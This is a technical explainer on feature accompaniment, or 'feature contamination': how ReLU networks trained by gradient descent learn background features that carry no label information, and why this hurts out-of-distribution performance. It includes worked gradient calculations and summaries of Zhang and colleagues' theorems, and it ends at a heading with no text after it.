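# Feature accompaniment: why neural networks learn background features that do not predict the label, and how this harms out-of-distribution generalisation

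## What is feature accompaniment?

Feature accompaniment is a neural network's tendency to learn background features alongside the features that predict the label, even when the background features carry no information about the label. The network's predictions can then get worse when the background changes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Feature Contamination* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2024), proved that this happens in a simple kind of network and gave evidence that it also happens in larger ones. They call it "feature contamination".

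Zhang and colleagues put the same brick-red border around every picture in a collection of small photographs in ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. The border is useless for telling a cat from a truck, because both have it. A classifier trained on these pictures learned red anyway. Visualisations of the features inside the network showed a clear change in colour, with areas of red.

A better-known failure comes from spurious correlation, a statistical link between a background feature and the label that holds in the training data but can break later. Most photographs of cows are taken in pastures, so a classifier can score well by treating grass as evidence for a cow, but it goes wrong when the cow stands somewhere else. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates this with a commercial image-tagging service. The service tagged a cow on an alpine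 pasture as "cow" with 99% confidence. Its top five tags for a cow on a beach included water and seashore but no animal, and a third photograph, also by the sea, got "mammal" but not "cow". The red border has no such link to any class, so spurious correlation cannot explain why the network learns it.

Natural data rarely separate the two cases so cleanly. Beery and colleagues also trained a classifier on pictures from ten fixed wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, then tested it on new pictures from those cameras and on pictures from nine others. It misclassified 19% of the animal pictures from the familiar cameras and 41% of those from the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups, so differences in how common each animal was probably don't explain the gap. But the mix varied from camera to camera, so the background helped predict the animal. The extra errors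 may come partly from spurious correlation and partly from accompaniment, and we can't tell from the error rates alone how much each contributes. To isolate accompaniment, Zhang and colleagues built an artificial data model in which the background does not help predict the label.

### Features and data

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 3,072 in all, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. In the theory, a feature is a direction in that space, meaning a fixed pattern, scaled to length one, that an image can contain in a larger or smaller amount. The direction for the red border has non-zero entries only at the edge pixels.

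A core feature predicts the label in every distribution under consideration. Every other feature is a background feature. Background features can include lighting or drawing style as well as the scenery behind an object.

With one feature of each kind, the data model is

*x* = *y* · *z*₁ · *m*₁ + *z*₂ · *m*₂

Here *x* is the input and *y* is the label, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The directions *m*₁ and *m*₂ represent the core and background features, respectively, and are perpendicular. The strengths *z*₁ and *z*₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn independently of each other and of the label. The label determines the sign of the core part but does not affect the background part. For example, if *z*₁ is 0.6 and *z*₂ is 0.5, a positive example contains 0.6 of the core feature and 0.5 of the background feature, while a negative example contains −0.6 and 0.5. The full model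 has many features of both kinds, all perpendicular to one another, each with its own independent strength.

The companion feature does not need to be correlated with the label. In this model *z*₂ has the same distribution in both classes, so its correlation with *y* is exactly zero, and someone who knew only *z*₂ could predict *y* no better than by tossing a coin. The proof does require the background feature to be consistently present, with an average strength above zero. Random speckle that brightens a pixel as often as it darkens it has an average of zero, so it falls outside the model. The red border is the extreme case, present at full strength in every picture. It also falls just outside the theorem, because Zhang and colleagues assume that the strength of each feature varies from one example to the next.

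Researchers use "spurious" both for features that correlate with the label and for features that do not. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), the spurious feature is correlated with the label. The task is XOR, in which the label depends on whether two bits differ. A number of examples that is enough for a small network to learn this task is no longer enough when the data also contain the correlated shortcut. *How spurious features are memorized* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2024) uses the word for features that are uncorrelated with the task.

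In this data model, a classifier can predict the label without using the background. Measuring *x* along *m*₁ gives *y* · *z*₁, whose sign is the label. The core features therefore contain all the information the task requires, and because they are perpendicular to the background features, a classifier can measure them without picking up any background. The networks in the theory can implement such a classifier with just two units, one measuring along *m*₁ and one in the opposite direction. If training produces a different classifier, the cause lies in the training process and the form of the network.

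Data are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same distribution as the training examples, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. In the model, the shift leaves the distribution of core strengths unchanged and affects only the background. Each background strength now lies between −1 and 0, so its average changes sign. For the border, this would loosely mean replacing red with the opposite colour. The classifier that ignores the background remains perfect under this shift. The shift is severe and convenient for a proof, but for shifts in real datasets, such as the change from photographs to sketches, we seldom know which features changed or by how much.

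### The network and its training

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron has one weight for each number in its input. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products to get its pre-activation. It then applies a non-linear function to the pre-activation, most simply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron is active when its pre-activation is positive and silent when it is negative.

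A neuron has one weight for each input value, so its weights also describe a direction in input space, and the pre-activation measures how much of that direction the input contains. For example, a neuron might have weights of 1 along *m*₁ and 0.8 along *m*₂. For the positive example above, its pre-activation is 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0, so it outputs 1.0. For the negative example, its pre-activation is −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, so it outputs zero. This neuron separates the two classes well on these examples, even though much of its weight lies along the background.

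Zhang and colleagues prove their main results for a network with two layers. A hidden layer of *m* neurons receives the input, and the output adds up what these neurons pass on:

*h*(*x*) = *a*₁ · ReLU(⟨*w*₁, *x*⟩) + … + *a*ₘ · ReLU(⟨*w*ₘ, *x*⟩)

The brackets stand for the multiply-and-add step, *w*₁ to *w*ₘ are the weight lists of the hidden neurons, and each *a* is either +1/*m* or −1/*m*. The network predicts +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. The hidden weights start as small random numbers and change during training. The *a* values are also random but stay fixed, which is a common simplification in this kind of mathematics.

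The measure of error in training is the hinge loss, max{1 − *y* · *h*(*x*), 0}. For an example with label +1, an output of 1.4 gives a loss of 0, an output of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.7 although its sign is right, and an output of −0.5 gives a loss of 1.5. The loss is zero only when the output has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. The network's risk on a distribution is its average loss over that distribution. ID risk is the risk on the training distribution. Zhang and colleagues define OOD risk as the highest risk on any of the distributions to which the network is supposed to generalise.

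Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, it draws a random batch of training examples, computes the gradient (how the loss on that batch would change with each weight) and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Weight decay also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so a weight moves toward zero unless the gradient updates counteract the shrinkage.

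In the setting of the proof, weight decay does not remove the weight along a useless border, because the gradient keeps renewing it. Each of the neurons that matter becomes active almost only for one class, so the two classes' background contributions to the gradient no longer cancel.

### Three meanings of "learned"

Saying that a network has "learned red" can mean that its weights point partly along the red direction, that red can be read from its internal outputs, or that its predictions depend on red. Each meaning needs a different test, and a network can pass one test but fail another.

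Weights are the most direct of these. Because the features are perpendicular, a neuron's weight list splits exactly into an amount along each core feature, an amount along each background feature, and a remainder that does not affect the neuron's response to any input. Zhang and colleagues call the whole weight list the neuron's "learned feature". They prove that after enough training steps, a fixed share of the hidden neurons have substantial weight on both core and background features. The sum of a neuron's background weights, each multiplied by its feature's average strength, is as large as the corresponding sum for the core features, apart from logarithmic factors.

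A network's representation of an input consists of the internal outputs it produces for that input. To test whether a feature can be read from these representations, researchers train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier, on them while keeping the network frozen. If the probe can tell inputs with a red border from inputs without one, the representations contain information about the border.

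Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, ran a language experiment similar to the border case. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. They then used a probe to predict the tense of new sentences, some past and some present, from the frozen representations. The probe was 78% to 83% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was about the same, 80% to 83%, for networks trained on equally large samples with mixed tenses.

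However, much of that information came from the word embeddings the networks started with, which are lists of numbers for words that an earlier system had learned from other text. Ravichander and colleagues compared networks with and without these embeddings, and the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82% to 61% for one architecture and from 84% to 60% for another when they were removed. Their probe was also a small non-linear network, which can extract more than a linear one. The experiment shows that a property with no use in training can be readable afterwards, but it is weaker evidence that the training put it there.

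A probe can decode features even from an untrained network. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used synthetic data in which they controlled which features mattered for the task. When two features predicted the label equally well, the trained network favoured the one that had been easier to decode before training. Training strengthened the relevant features and partly suppressed the irrelevant ones. This suppression need not contradict accompaniment, because a probe measures how well a classifier can distinguish a feature's values in the representation, whereas the theorem is about the weight that builds up along the feature's direction. For example, a constant border adds the same amount to a neuron's pre-activation for every training image, so it can change the neuron's behaviour considerably without helping a probe tell those images apart.

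Someone who uses the classifier cares whether its output depends on the background. We can test this by changing the background while holding the core features fixed and seeing whether the output changes. It may not change, even if neurons have weight along a background feature. Suppose that a second neuron joins the one described earlier, with weights of 1 along *m*₁ and −0.8 along *m*₂, and that the output adds the two with equal weight. For the positive example, the neurons pass on 1.0 and 0.2. If the background strength changes from 0.5 to −0.5, they pass on 0.2 and 1.0. The sum is 1.2 in both cases, so the background has no effect as long as both neurons stay active.

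A feature's usefulness for a task also does not reliably show whether a model's output depends on it. Tense was useless in the training task of Ravichander and colleagues, but we cannot tell from accuracy on past-tense sentences whether switching to the present tense would change the predictions. Similarly, changing a red border may change the output even though the border is just as useless for the task.

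The main theorems of Zhang and colleagues connect weights to dependence and do not address readability. In their network, the neurons that respond to a given class acquire background weight of the same sign, so their effects add up instead of cancelling as in the two-neuron example. As the number of features in the model grows, the trained network's ID risk tends to zero, but its OOD risk stays at a constant level, up to logarithmic factors. A classifier that ignored the background would have made no errors on either distribution.

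## Why does training put weight on features that do not predict the label?

A single training step on two examples shows the main cause. The neuron from the earlier example has weights of 1 on the core feature and 0.8 on the background feature, and here its output weight is positive. The positive example contains 0.6 of the core feature and 0.5 of the background feature, and the negative example contains −0.6 and 0.5. If the loss is above zero on both, the step adds a small multiple of the positive example to the neuron's weights, because the neuron is active on that example. This raises the core weight in proportion to 0.6 and the background weight in proportion to 0.5. The neuron is silent on the negative example, so that example does not change its weights.

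Without the ReLU, the neuron would respond to both examples. The second has the opposite label, so the step would subtract its core value of −0.6 and its background value of 0.5. This would raise the core weight by another 0.6 and lower the background weight by 0.5, for a total change of 1.2 along the core and zero along the background. The two classes cancel each other's effect on the background only in a neuron that responds to both.

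Zhang and colleagues prove that this failure to cancel persists through training in a network with many neurons and features.

### The full model

With *d*₀ features instead of two, an input in their data model is

*x* = (sum over core features of *y* · *z*ⱼ · *m*ⱼ) + (sum over background features of *z*ⱼ · *m*ⱼ)

The averages and variances of the training strengths *z*ⱼ do not shrink as the model grows. Core features make up a fixed share of the *d*₀ features. Background features are somewhat fewer, in proportion to *d*₀/log *d*₀. The input dimension *d* is much larger than the number of features and grows at least as fast as *d*₀^2.01.

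The network's *m* hidden neurons have no biases, which are constants added to a neuron's pre-activation whatever the input. Each hidden weight is initially drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/*d*. The output weights are fixed at +1/*m* or −1/*m*. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) uses the same output weights, and its inputs also combine a label-dependent signal with label-independent noise.

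A neuron's *own class* is the class whose label has the same sign as its output weight. An active neuron moves the network's output toward that label, which is correct for examples of its own class and wrong for the rest.

### The push on one feature

If *y* · *h*(*x*) is above 1, the hinge loss is zero and stays zero under small changes to the weights, so the example does not affect the weight update. Otherwise the loss is 1 − *y* · *h*(*x*), and training lowers it by raising *y* · *h*(*x*).

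Neuron *k* affects *h*(*x*) only through the term *a*ₖ · ReLU(⟨*w*ₖ, *x*⟩). If the neuron is silent, the term stays at zero under a small change in its weights. If it is active, the term equals *a*ₖ · ⟨*w*ₖ, *x*⟩, and its gradient with respect to *w*ₖ is *a*ₖ · *x*. So an example that activates the neuron and has a loss above zero contributes the change

*η* · *a*ₖ · *y* · *x*

where *η* is the step size. Other examples contribute nothing.

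To find the change along one feature, we measure this expression along *m*ⱼ. The features are perpendicular and have length one, so only feature *j* counts. The input contains *y* · *z*ⱼ of a core feature and *z*ⱼ of a background feature, which gives

- core feature: *η* · *a*ₖ · *y* · *y* · *z*ⱼ = *η* · *a*ₖ · *z*ⱼ
- background feature: *η* · *a*ₖ · *y* · *z*ⱼ

In the first line the two labels multiply to 1, so every example that activates the neuron moves its core weight in the same direction, regardless of the example's class. In the second line one label remains, so examples of the neuron's own class raise its background weight and examples of the other class lower it.

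The last step is to average over the training distribution. Let *O*ⱼ be the average of *z*ⱼ when we count only examples that belong to the neuron's own class, activate it and have a loss above zero, and enter zero for all others. Let *R*ⱼ be the same average for the other class. Leaving out the step size, the average push is

- core feature: ±(1/*m*) · (*O*ⱼ + *R*ⱼ), with the sign of the neuron's output weight
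- background feature: (1/*m*) · (*O*ⱼ − *R*ⱼ)

The second expression is central to Zhang and colleagues' argument. It is positive whenever the neuron responds more to its own class. It also has no ± sign, so neurons of both classes acquire positive weight on the background, whereas their core weights have opposite signs.

In practice, each step uses the average over a random batch instead of the full average. Zhang and colleagues assume fresh examples at every step and batches so large that the difference is negligible.

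### A worked example

A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much the activation pattern matters. Assume that every feature's strength averages 1/2, that the classes are equally common and that the loss is above zero on every example. The last assumption is reasonable early in training, when the network's outputs are close to zero. Assume also that one feature's strength barely affects whether the neuron is active, which is plausible when there are many features. Let the neuron be active with probability *p* on its own class and *q* on the other.

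Half of the examples belong to the neuron's own class, a fraction *p* of those activate it, and the average strength is 1/2. So *O*ⱼ is 1/2 · *p* · 1/2 = *p*/4, and similarly *R*ⱼ is *q*/4. In units of 1/*m*, the push has size (*p* + *q*)/4 on a core feature and (*p* − *q*)/4 on a background feature.

| Neuron | *p* | *q* | Core push | Background push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally active for both classes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
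| Slightly selective | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Fully selective | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Linear, always active | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first three neurons are active equally often overall and learn the core feature at the same rate. They differ only in how unevenly their activity is split between the two classes, and that difference alone raises the background push from zero to the size of the core push.

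A fully selective neuron learns core and background features equally because all the examples that change its weights have the same label. It does not activate on the other class, so it gets no gradient from those examples. Within one class, a core feature and a background feature look alike, since each is a fixed pattern that is always present in varying amounts. They can be distinguished only by comparing the classes, because the core pattern changes sign between them and the background pattern does not.

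### How neurons become selective

Because the starting weights are random, some neurons begin more active on their own class and others on the opposite one, and these preferences roughly cancel across the layer. The core push breaks this symmetry because it has the same direction for all neurons with the same output sign. It raises their response to their own class and lowers their response to the other.

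A neuron can become selective for one class while each of its weights has hardly moved. Suppose there are 100 core and 20 background features, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a neuron starts with an average pre-activation of zero on both classes, so it is active on about half of each. Suppose each core weight then moves toward the neuron's own class by a tenth of the typical size of a starting weight, and the background weights have not yet moved. The neuron is now active on about 94% of its own class and 6% of the other, because the 100 small changes add up while the random starting weights largely offset one another.

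The proof follows only neurons with a lucky initialisation, which Zhang and colleagues compare to winning lottery tickets. A neuron is lucky for a class if its output weight has the matching sign and its average pre-activation on that class is above a positive threshold. They set the threshold to the same order as the typical random variation between neurons, √(*d*₀/*d*), so a fixed share of neurons passes it. If the threshold were exactly one standard deviation, for example, about 16% of neurons would exceed it and half of those would have the right output sign, so about 8% of the layer would be lucky for each class.

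A lucky neuron's average pre-activation on its own class rises at each step by an amount of order *η* · *d*₀/*m*, because each of the *d*₀ features contributes a term of order 1/*m*. The neuron therefore stays lucky. Its average pre-activation on the other class falls at a rate that depends on how often it is still active there, so the fall slows as the neuron becomes inactive on that class.

Zhang and colleagues turn these averages into probabilities using the Berry–Esseen theorem, which bounds how far the distribution of a sum of independent random numbers can be from a normal distribution. The pre-activation is such a sum, so the chance that it is positive depends on its average relative to its spread. Their lemma assumes that a neuron's weights on different features have comparable sizes. Random normal weights don't strictly satisfy this, since a few start very near zero, but the theorem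 only requires that no small group of weights dominates the sum, which is very likely when there are many features.

Theorem 4.1 establishes an activation asymmetry after a number of training steps of order *m*/(*η*√*d*), ignoring logarithmic factors. With high probability over the random initialisation, a fixed share of the neurons for each class are then each active on examples of their own class with probability 1 − O(1/√*d*₀), where *d*₀ is the number of features. The probability that each of these neurons is active on examples of the other class tends to zero as the model grows.

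Neurons with unfavourable initial weights can behave differently. In the simplified calculation, a neuron active only on the wrong class has *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, so its core push is 0.25 in the right direction and its background push is −0.25. Both pushes reduce its response to the wrong class. It may later become active on its own class, or become inactive on both classes and stop learning. The proof puts upper limits on what such neurons can do but does not track their background weights.

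### How much background weight builds up

Once a neuron is selective, the two classes' effects on its background weights no longer cancel, and those weights grow steadily. Theorem 4.2 of Zhang and colleagues describes the result using the two sums mentioned earlier. The core sum adds up a neuron's core weights and the background sum adds up its background weights, with each weight multiplied by its feature's average strength. Apart from the sign of the label, each sum is the average contribution of its group of features to the neuron's pre-activation. After on the order of *m*/(*η* · *d*₀) steps, a fixed share of the neurons has a core sum of constant size, whose sign depends on the neuron's class, and a positive background sum of the same size, up to logarithmic factors.

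Each step adds an amount of order *η* · *d*₀/*m* to the core sum, so *m*/(*η* · *d*₀) steps bring it to order 1. The background sum grows a little more slowly because there are fewer background features. The theorem concerns the sum and does not guarantee a minimum weight on each background feature. However, training pushes the weight on each background feature upward as long as that feature's average strength is positive.

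For example, with 100 features, 1,000 neurons, a million input dimensions and a step size of 0.01, neurons become selective after about 100 steps and build up substantial weights after about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Most of the learning therefore happens after the background has stopped cancelling. The large input dimension makes the random starting weights small and easy to override. The ratio of the first time to the second is *d*₀/√*d*. If *d* is only just above *d*₀², as the theorem allows, the first time is much shorter than the second only in enormous models.

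### Why weight decay does not stop it

Weight decay shrinks each weight by a fraction *ηλ* per step, where *λ* is the decay strength. Zhang and colleagues assume that *λ* is at most of order *d*₀/*m*^1.01. While a neuron's sums are of order 1, decay therefore removes at most about *η* · *d*₀/*m*^1.01 per step, and the gradient adds about *η* · *d*₀/*m*. The ratio of loss to gain is at most about *m*^−0.01, which tends to zero as the network grows, so the sums still grow.

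The ratio tends to zero very slowly, though. For a network with a million hidden neurons, it is still about 0.87, ignoring the unspecified constants. The assumption is enough to prove a theorem about the limit, but we can infer little from it about the decay settings people use in practice.

A better reason to expect weight decay to fail is that it shrinks background and core weights by the same proportion. If the pushes stayed constant, each weight would level off at its push divided by *λ*. Stronger decay would then make both kinds of weight smaller without changing their ratio, which is one to one in a fully selective neuron.

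Weight decay, which penalises the squared length of the weight list, can even favour putting weight on the background. Suppose there is one core feature and one background feature, both always at strength 1, and a neuron must have a pre-activation of 1 on its own class. With weights of 1 on the core and 0 on the background, the squared length is 1. With weights of 0.5 on each, the pre-activation is still 1, but the squared length is 0.5. On the other class, the core contributes −0.5 and the background 0.5, so the pre-activation is 0 and the neuron with shared weights adds nothing there either. Sharing the weight therefore fits the training data with a smaller penalty, even though the background does not help tell the classes apart.

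A linear neuron cannot reduce its weight norm this way. It must output 1 on its own class and −1 on the other, but weights of 0.5 on the core and background features give 0 on the other class. Only the core feature can make the output differ between the classes.

### Linear networks and balanced classes

To confirm that the ReLU is responsible, Zhang and colleagues replace it with the identity function, which passes every number on unchanged, so every neuron responds to every example. The derivation is the same but without the activity condition, so *O*ⱼ and *R*ⱼ are equal for each background feature and the average push is zero. They prove in Theorem 4.4 that, over the same number of steps, no background weight in the linear network exceeds order 1/√*d*, apart from logarithmic factors, which is about the size of the random starting weights.

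Training adds only positive background weights to a selective neuron in the ReLU network, so even small ones add up, whereas the background weights in the linear network keep their random signs and mostly offset one another.

The cancellation also depends on the classes being equally common. If 90% of the examples are positive, the simplified calculation for a linear neuron with a positive output weight gives a push of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4 on a background feature, compared with 0.5 on a core feature. The background feature is still independent of the label, so it does not help predict the label. But the gradient depends on the average of *y* · *z*ⱼ. For independent quantities, this is the average of *y* times the average of *z*ⱼ, which is zero only if at least one of the two averages is zero.

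The linear neuron here learns how common the labels are. A background that is always present gives it a way to raise its output on every input, which lowers the loss when most labels are positive. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, proved that, under certain symmetry conditions on the data, linear networks with bias terms first learn to output the average label for every input, and only later learn to tell inputs apart. They found the same early phase in convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, and in networks without bias terms when the inputs had enough structure in common. When labels of +1 and −1 are equally common, the average label is zero, so there is no constant output to learn.

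Class imbalance is therefore a second way for an uninformative background to gain weight, even without any activation asymmetry. It can arise in a dataset with ten equally common classes, because if a separate output learns to distinguish cats from everything else, only a tenth of its examples are positive. The balanced two-class model has no such imbalance, so it is a cleaner test of the ReLU's effect.

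### When the background averages zero

The background push is proportional to the feature's average strength. If a feature is positive as often as negative and averages zero, *O*ⱼ and *R*ⱼ both vanish in the simplified calculation, however selective the neuron is. A small push can remain, because a neuron that already has positive weight on the feature is slightly more likely to activate on examples where the feature is strong. This small push also disappears in a fully selective neuron, which is active on every example of its own class.

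Accompaniment is related to the old practical advice to shift the inputs so that each has a mean of zero. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) recommends this because otherwise the weights of a first-layer neuron have to increase or decrease together. The same happens to a selective neuron in the data model, because all the features of its own class push its weights up or down together.

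In the data model, such a shift would remove the main push. The core features cancel between the classes when the training inputs are averaged, so the average contains only the background features at their average strengths. Subtracting it from every input gives each background feature a mean of zero. For the red border, this would mean subtracting the average value of each pixel separately. Subtracting one average per colour channel, which is also common, would leave the border far from zero. In a deeper network, centring the inputs only fixes the first layer. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the next layer's inputs have positive averages again.

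Backgrounds that average zero can still cause trouble, because in a finite training set an irrelevant input will correlate slightly with the label by chance. In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) consider *n* examples and *d*_B independent background inputs with mean zero and variance *σ*². For each input, they average the product of label and background over the examples. The squares of these averages add up to *d*_B · *σ*²/*n* on average, which is 0.3 for 3,000 inputs of variance 1 and 10,000 examples. Each chance correlation is tiny, but a network can exploit all of them together.

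Zhang and Liu also tested whether the network's ability to adapt to irrelevant inputs matters. They trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons on a task with 3,124 inputs, many of them irrelevant, and no spurious correlation. On the hardest part of the task, all 20 optimiser settings they tried gave accuracies between 49.86% and 50.53%, which is chance level. They then froze the first-layer weights attached to the irrelevant inputs at their random starting values, so the network still received these inputs but could no longer adjust to them. Accuracy rose to between 68% and 71% for the three optimisers they compared. Removing the irrelevant inputs only after normal training left accuracy near chance, so the damage occurred during training.

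This failure differs from accompaniment because the networks did badly on new data even though the irrelevant inputs had the same distribution as before. In the theory of Zhang and colleagues, networks do well until the background changes. The theory also assumes fresh, very large batches, which rule out chance matches between irrelevant features and the label. The freezing experiment shows that adjustable weights on irrelevant inputs can do harm even when those inputs have no systematic link to the label. It does not show how, because freezing some weights also changes how the others develop, and Zhang and Liu chose the learning rate separately for each condition.

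### A background in place of a bias

The networks in the theory have no bias terms, but a constant background feature can act as one. If a feature has strength 1 in every input, a weight of 0.5 on it adds 0.5 to every pre-activation, exactly as a bias of 0.5 would. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) notes that in image datasets where some pixels never vary, those pixels act as a bias for any hidden neuron. Conversely, Rubruck and colleagues treat a bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The red border comes close to such an input, and a background feature with varying strength is a noisier version of it.

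The gradient calculation suggests that accompaniment is not just a side effect of leaving out the biases. A trainable bias would receive its own push of size (*p* − *q*)/2 in the units used above, but the push on the background would still be (*p* − *q*)/4. The bias could change that second push only indirectly, by altering how often the neuron is active.

The argument from weight decay, by contrast, suggests that a bias can replace some or all of the background weight. In the example with one core and one background feature, a neuron with a bias that is exempt from decay can use a core weight of 0.5, a bias of 0.5 and no background weight. Its pre-activation is still 1 on its own class and 0 on the other, but the squared length of its weights falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If decay applies to the bias too, the solution with the smallest sum of squares, including the bias, puts 0.25 on the bias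 and 0.25 on the background. So a bias does not stop background weight from building up early in training, but it could reduce the amount that remains after long training with substantial decay. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the effect also occurred in networks with trainable biases and in those with other activation functions.

A bias and a background weight are interchangeable only while the background stays the same. If the background feature's value falls or turns negative, so does the weight's contribution, but the bias does not change.

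### Overlap and the number of features

Because the core and background features are perpendicular, overlap between their directions cannot explain why the network learns the background. If their inner product were 0.3 instead of zero, a neuron with a weight of 1 along the core direction alone would respond to one unit of background with 0.3. Any network that learned the core feature this way would also pick up some background, with or without a ReLU. A classifier could avoid this, but it would have to learn to measure only the part of the core direction that is perpendicular to the background.

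The red border meets the condition because it and the picture occupy different pixels. Grass and cows are less cleanly separated, since the same pixels can show grass in one photograph and a cow in another. In natural images, overlap and activation asymmetry may both contribute to the weight on features that do not predict the label. Zhang and colleagues state that their results extend to features that are not perpendicular, but their proofs cover only perpendicular ones.

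The proof also relies on the core features outnumbering the background features. As a selective neuron learns, its growing core weights lower its pre-activation on the other class, while its growing background weights raise it. With more core features, the first effect is stronger and the neuron stays inactive on the other class. If the background effect is stronger, the neuron starts to respond to that class again, and those examples then reduce its background weights again.

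This feedback limits accompaniment but does not remove it. In the simplified calculation, if there are twice as many background features as core features and a neuron is always active on its own class, the two effects balance when the neuron is active on a third of the other class. The push is then 1/3 on each core feature and 1/6 on each background feature. Each background weight grows half as fast as each core weight, but there are twice as many background weights, so the two groups contribute equally to the neuron's average pre-activation on its own class.

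## How does a learned background feature harm predictions when the background changes?

A neuron adds up what it picks up from the core features and from the background before it applies the ReLU. On an example of its own class, its pre-activation is

*C* + *B*

where *C* is the core part, meaning the sum of the core weights, each multiplied by its feature's strength and counted as positive if it favours the neuron's own class. The background part *B* is the same kind of sum over the background features. On the other class the core part changes sign, so the pre-activation is −*C* + *B*. During training, a selective neuron has a positive *B* on both classes. If the background strengths turn negative, *B* turns negative too, and the neuron responds less to every input.

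This joining of the two parts in one pre-activation is called coupling, and its effect depends on whether the neuron stays active. While the neuron is active, the ReLU passes the pre-activation on unchanged, so a weaker background lowers the output, but a stronger core feature still raises it by as much as before. If the pre-activation drops below zero, the neuron outputs zero, and the core evidence is lost as well. Zhang and colleagues describe both effects and treat the silencing of a neuron as the extreme case. With a smooth activation function such as GELU, the transition is gradual, but a strongly negative pre-activation still blocks nearly all of the core evidence.

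### Two worked examples

Two invented networks, not taken from the paper, show the difference. Each network's neurons are split evenly between the two classes. Neurons of opposite classes have the same background weights and opposite core weights. All figures are averages over examples.

In the first network, a positive-class neuron has a weight of 1 on each of 30 core features and 10 background features, and every feature has an average strength of 0.5. The neuron's pre-activation on a positive example is 15 + 5 = 20. If the average background strength changes to −0.5, the pre-activation falls to 15 − 5 = 10. The neuron stays active and the negative-class neurons stay inactive, so the predicted label is still right. But the change halves the margin, *y* · *h*(*x*), which is positive when the label is right and whose size shows how far the output is from changing sign.

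Individual examples vary little around these averages. If the strengths are spread evenly over their ranges, the standard deviation of the pre-activation is about 1.8, so negative values are extremely rare when the average is 10. Even if every background strength fell to −1, the lowest value the data model allows, the average would still be 15 − 10 = 5.

A fainter background can do more damage if it has many features. Suppose the second network has the same core features but 100 background features, each with an average strength of 0.2 and a weight of 0.4. The smaller weight is consistent with the gradient calculation, in which a fully selective neuron's weights grow in proportion to the average strengths of their features. The pre-activation is 15 + 100 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 23. If the average background strength becomes −0.9, the pre-activation falls to 15 − 36 = −21. The neuron then outputs zero,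 so the core features contribute nothing to the output even though their part of the pre-activation is still 15.

| Average on a positive example | 10 background features, training | 10 background features, shifted | 100 background features, training | 100 background features, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core part, positive-class neuron | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Background part | 5 | −5 | 8 | −36 |
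| Pre-activation, positive-class neuron | 20 | 10 | 23 | −21 |
| Pre-activation, negative-class neuron | −10 | −20 | −7 | −51 |
| Network output | 10 | 5 | 11.5 | 0 |

With 100 background features, the output after the shift is zero for both classes, so it indicates neither label rather than the wrong one. This happens because neurons of both classes have positive weights on the background, and the shift makes them all inactive.

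In a symmetrical network like this one, only a weaker or reversed background harms predictions. If the average background strength rose from 0.2 to 0.9 instead, the two pre-activations on a positive example would be 51 and 21. Both groups of neurons would be active, and their background parts would cancel, giving an output of 15 compared with 11.5 in training.

### Theorem 4.3

Zhang and colleagues state the effect on the whole network in Theorem 4.3. The test distribution is the one introduced with the data model, where every background strength lies between −1 and 0. The new average must be a fixed distance below zero but does not have to mirror the old one, so the theorem allows both of the shifts in the examples. After a number of steps of order *m*/(*η* · *d*₀), ignoring logarithmic factors, the trained network satisfies with high probability

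- ID risk ≤ *o*(1)
- OOD risk = Θ̃(1)

The first line means that the ID risk tends to zero as the model grows. In the second line, Θ̃(1) means constant up to factors that are powers of a logarithm.

The risk in both lines is the average hinge loss, not the share of wrong labels. A wrong prediction has a loss of at least 1, so the error rate can't exceed the risk, and a low ID risk guarantees few errors on the training distribution. A high OOD risk doesn't guarantee many OOD errors, because a correct prediction also has a positive loss when its margin is below 1. For example, if every output had the right sign and a size of 0.9, the risk would be 0.1 and the error rate zero.

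How much a background change raises the loss depends on the scale of the weights. In the network with 10 background features, the output falls from 10 to 5, and the loss is zero at both values. But outputs that large are unlikely, because hinge-loss training stops updating on an example once its margin exceeds 1. If all the weights were eight times smaller, the output would fall from 1.25 to 0.625 and the loss would rise from 0 to 0.375, though the network would still predict almost every label correctly.

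Lost margin can still lead to errors when something else also lowers the output. Suppose blur or an unusual camera angle lowers it by 0.7. With the training background, the output is still 0.55 and the prediction is right. With the shifted background, the output is −0.075 and the prediction is wrong. The theorem does not include such disturbances, so we can't use it to estimate how often they cause errors.

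A spurious correlation can produce wrong labels more directly. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves that, as the input dimension grows, a two-layer ReLU network's accuracy tends to 100% when the shortcut agrees with the label and to zero when it points the other way. The proof requires the share of training examples with a misleading shortcut to shrink toward zero. Early in training, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as its output weight, so reversing the shortcut deactivates the neurons for the right label and activates those for the wrong one. In accompaniment, the background weights have the same sign in the neurons for both classes, so reversing the background weakens both groups.

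### An exactly mirrored background

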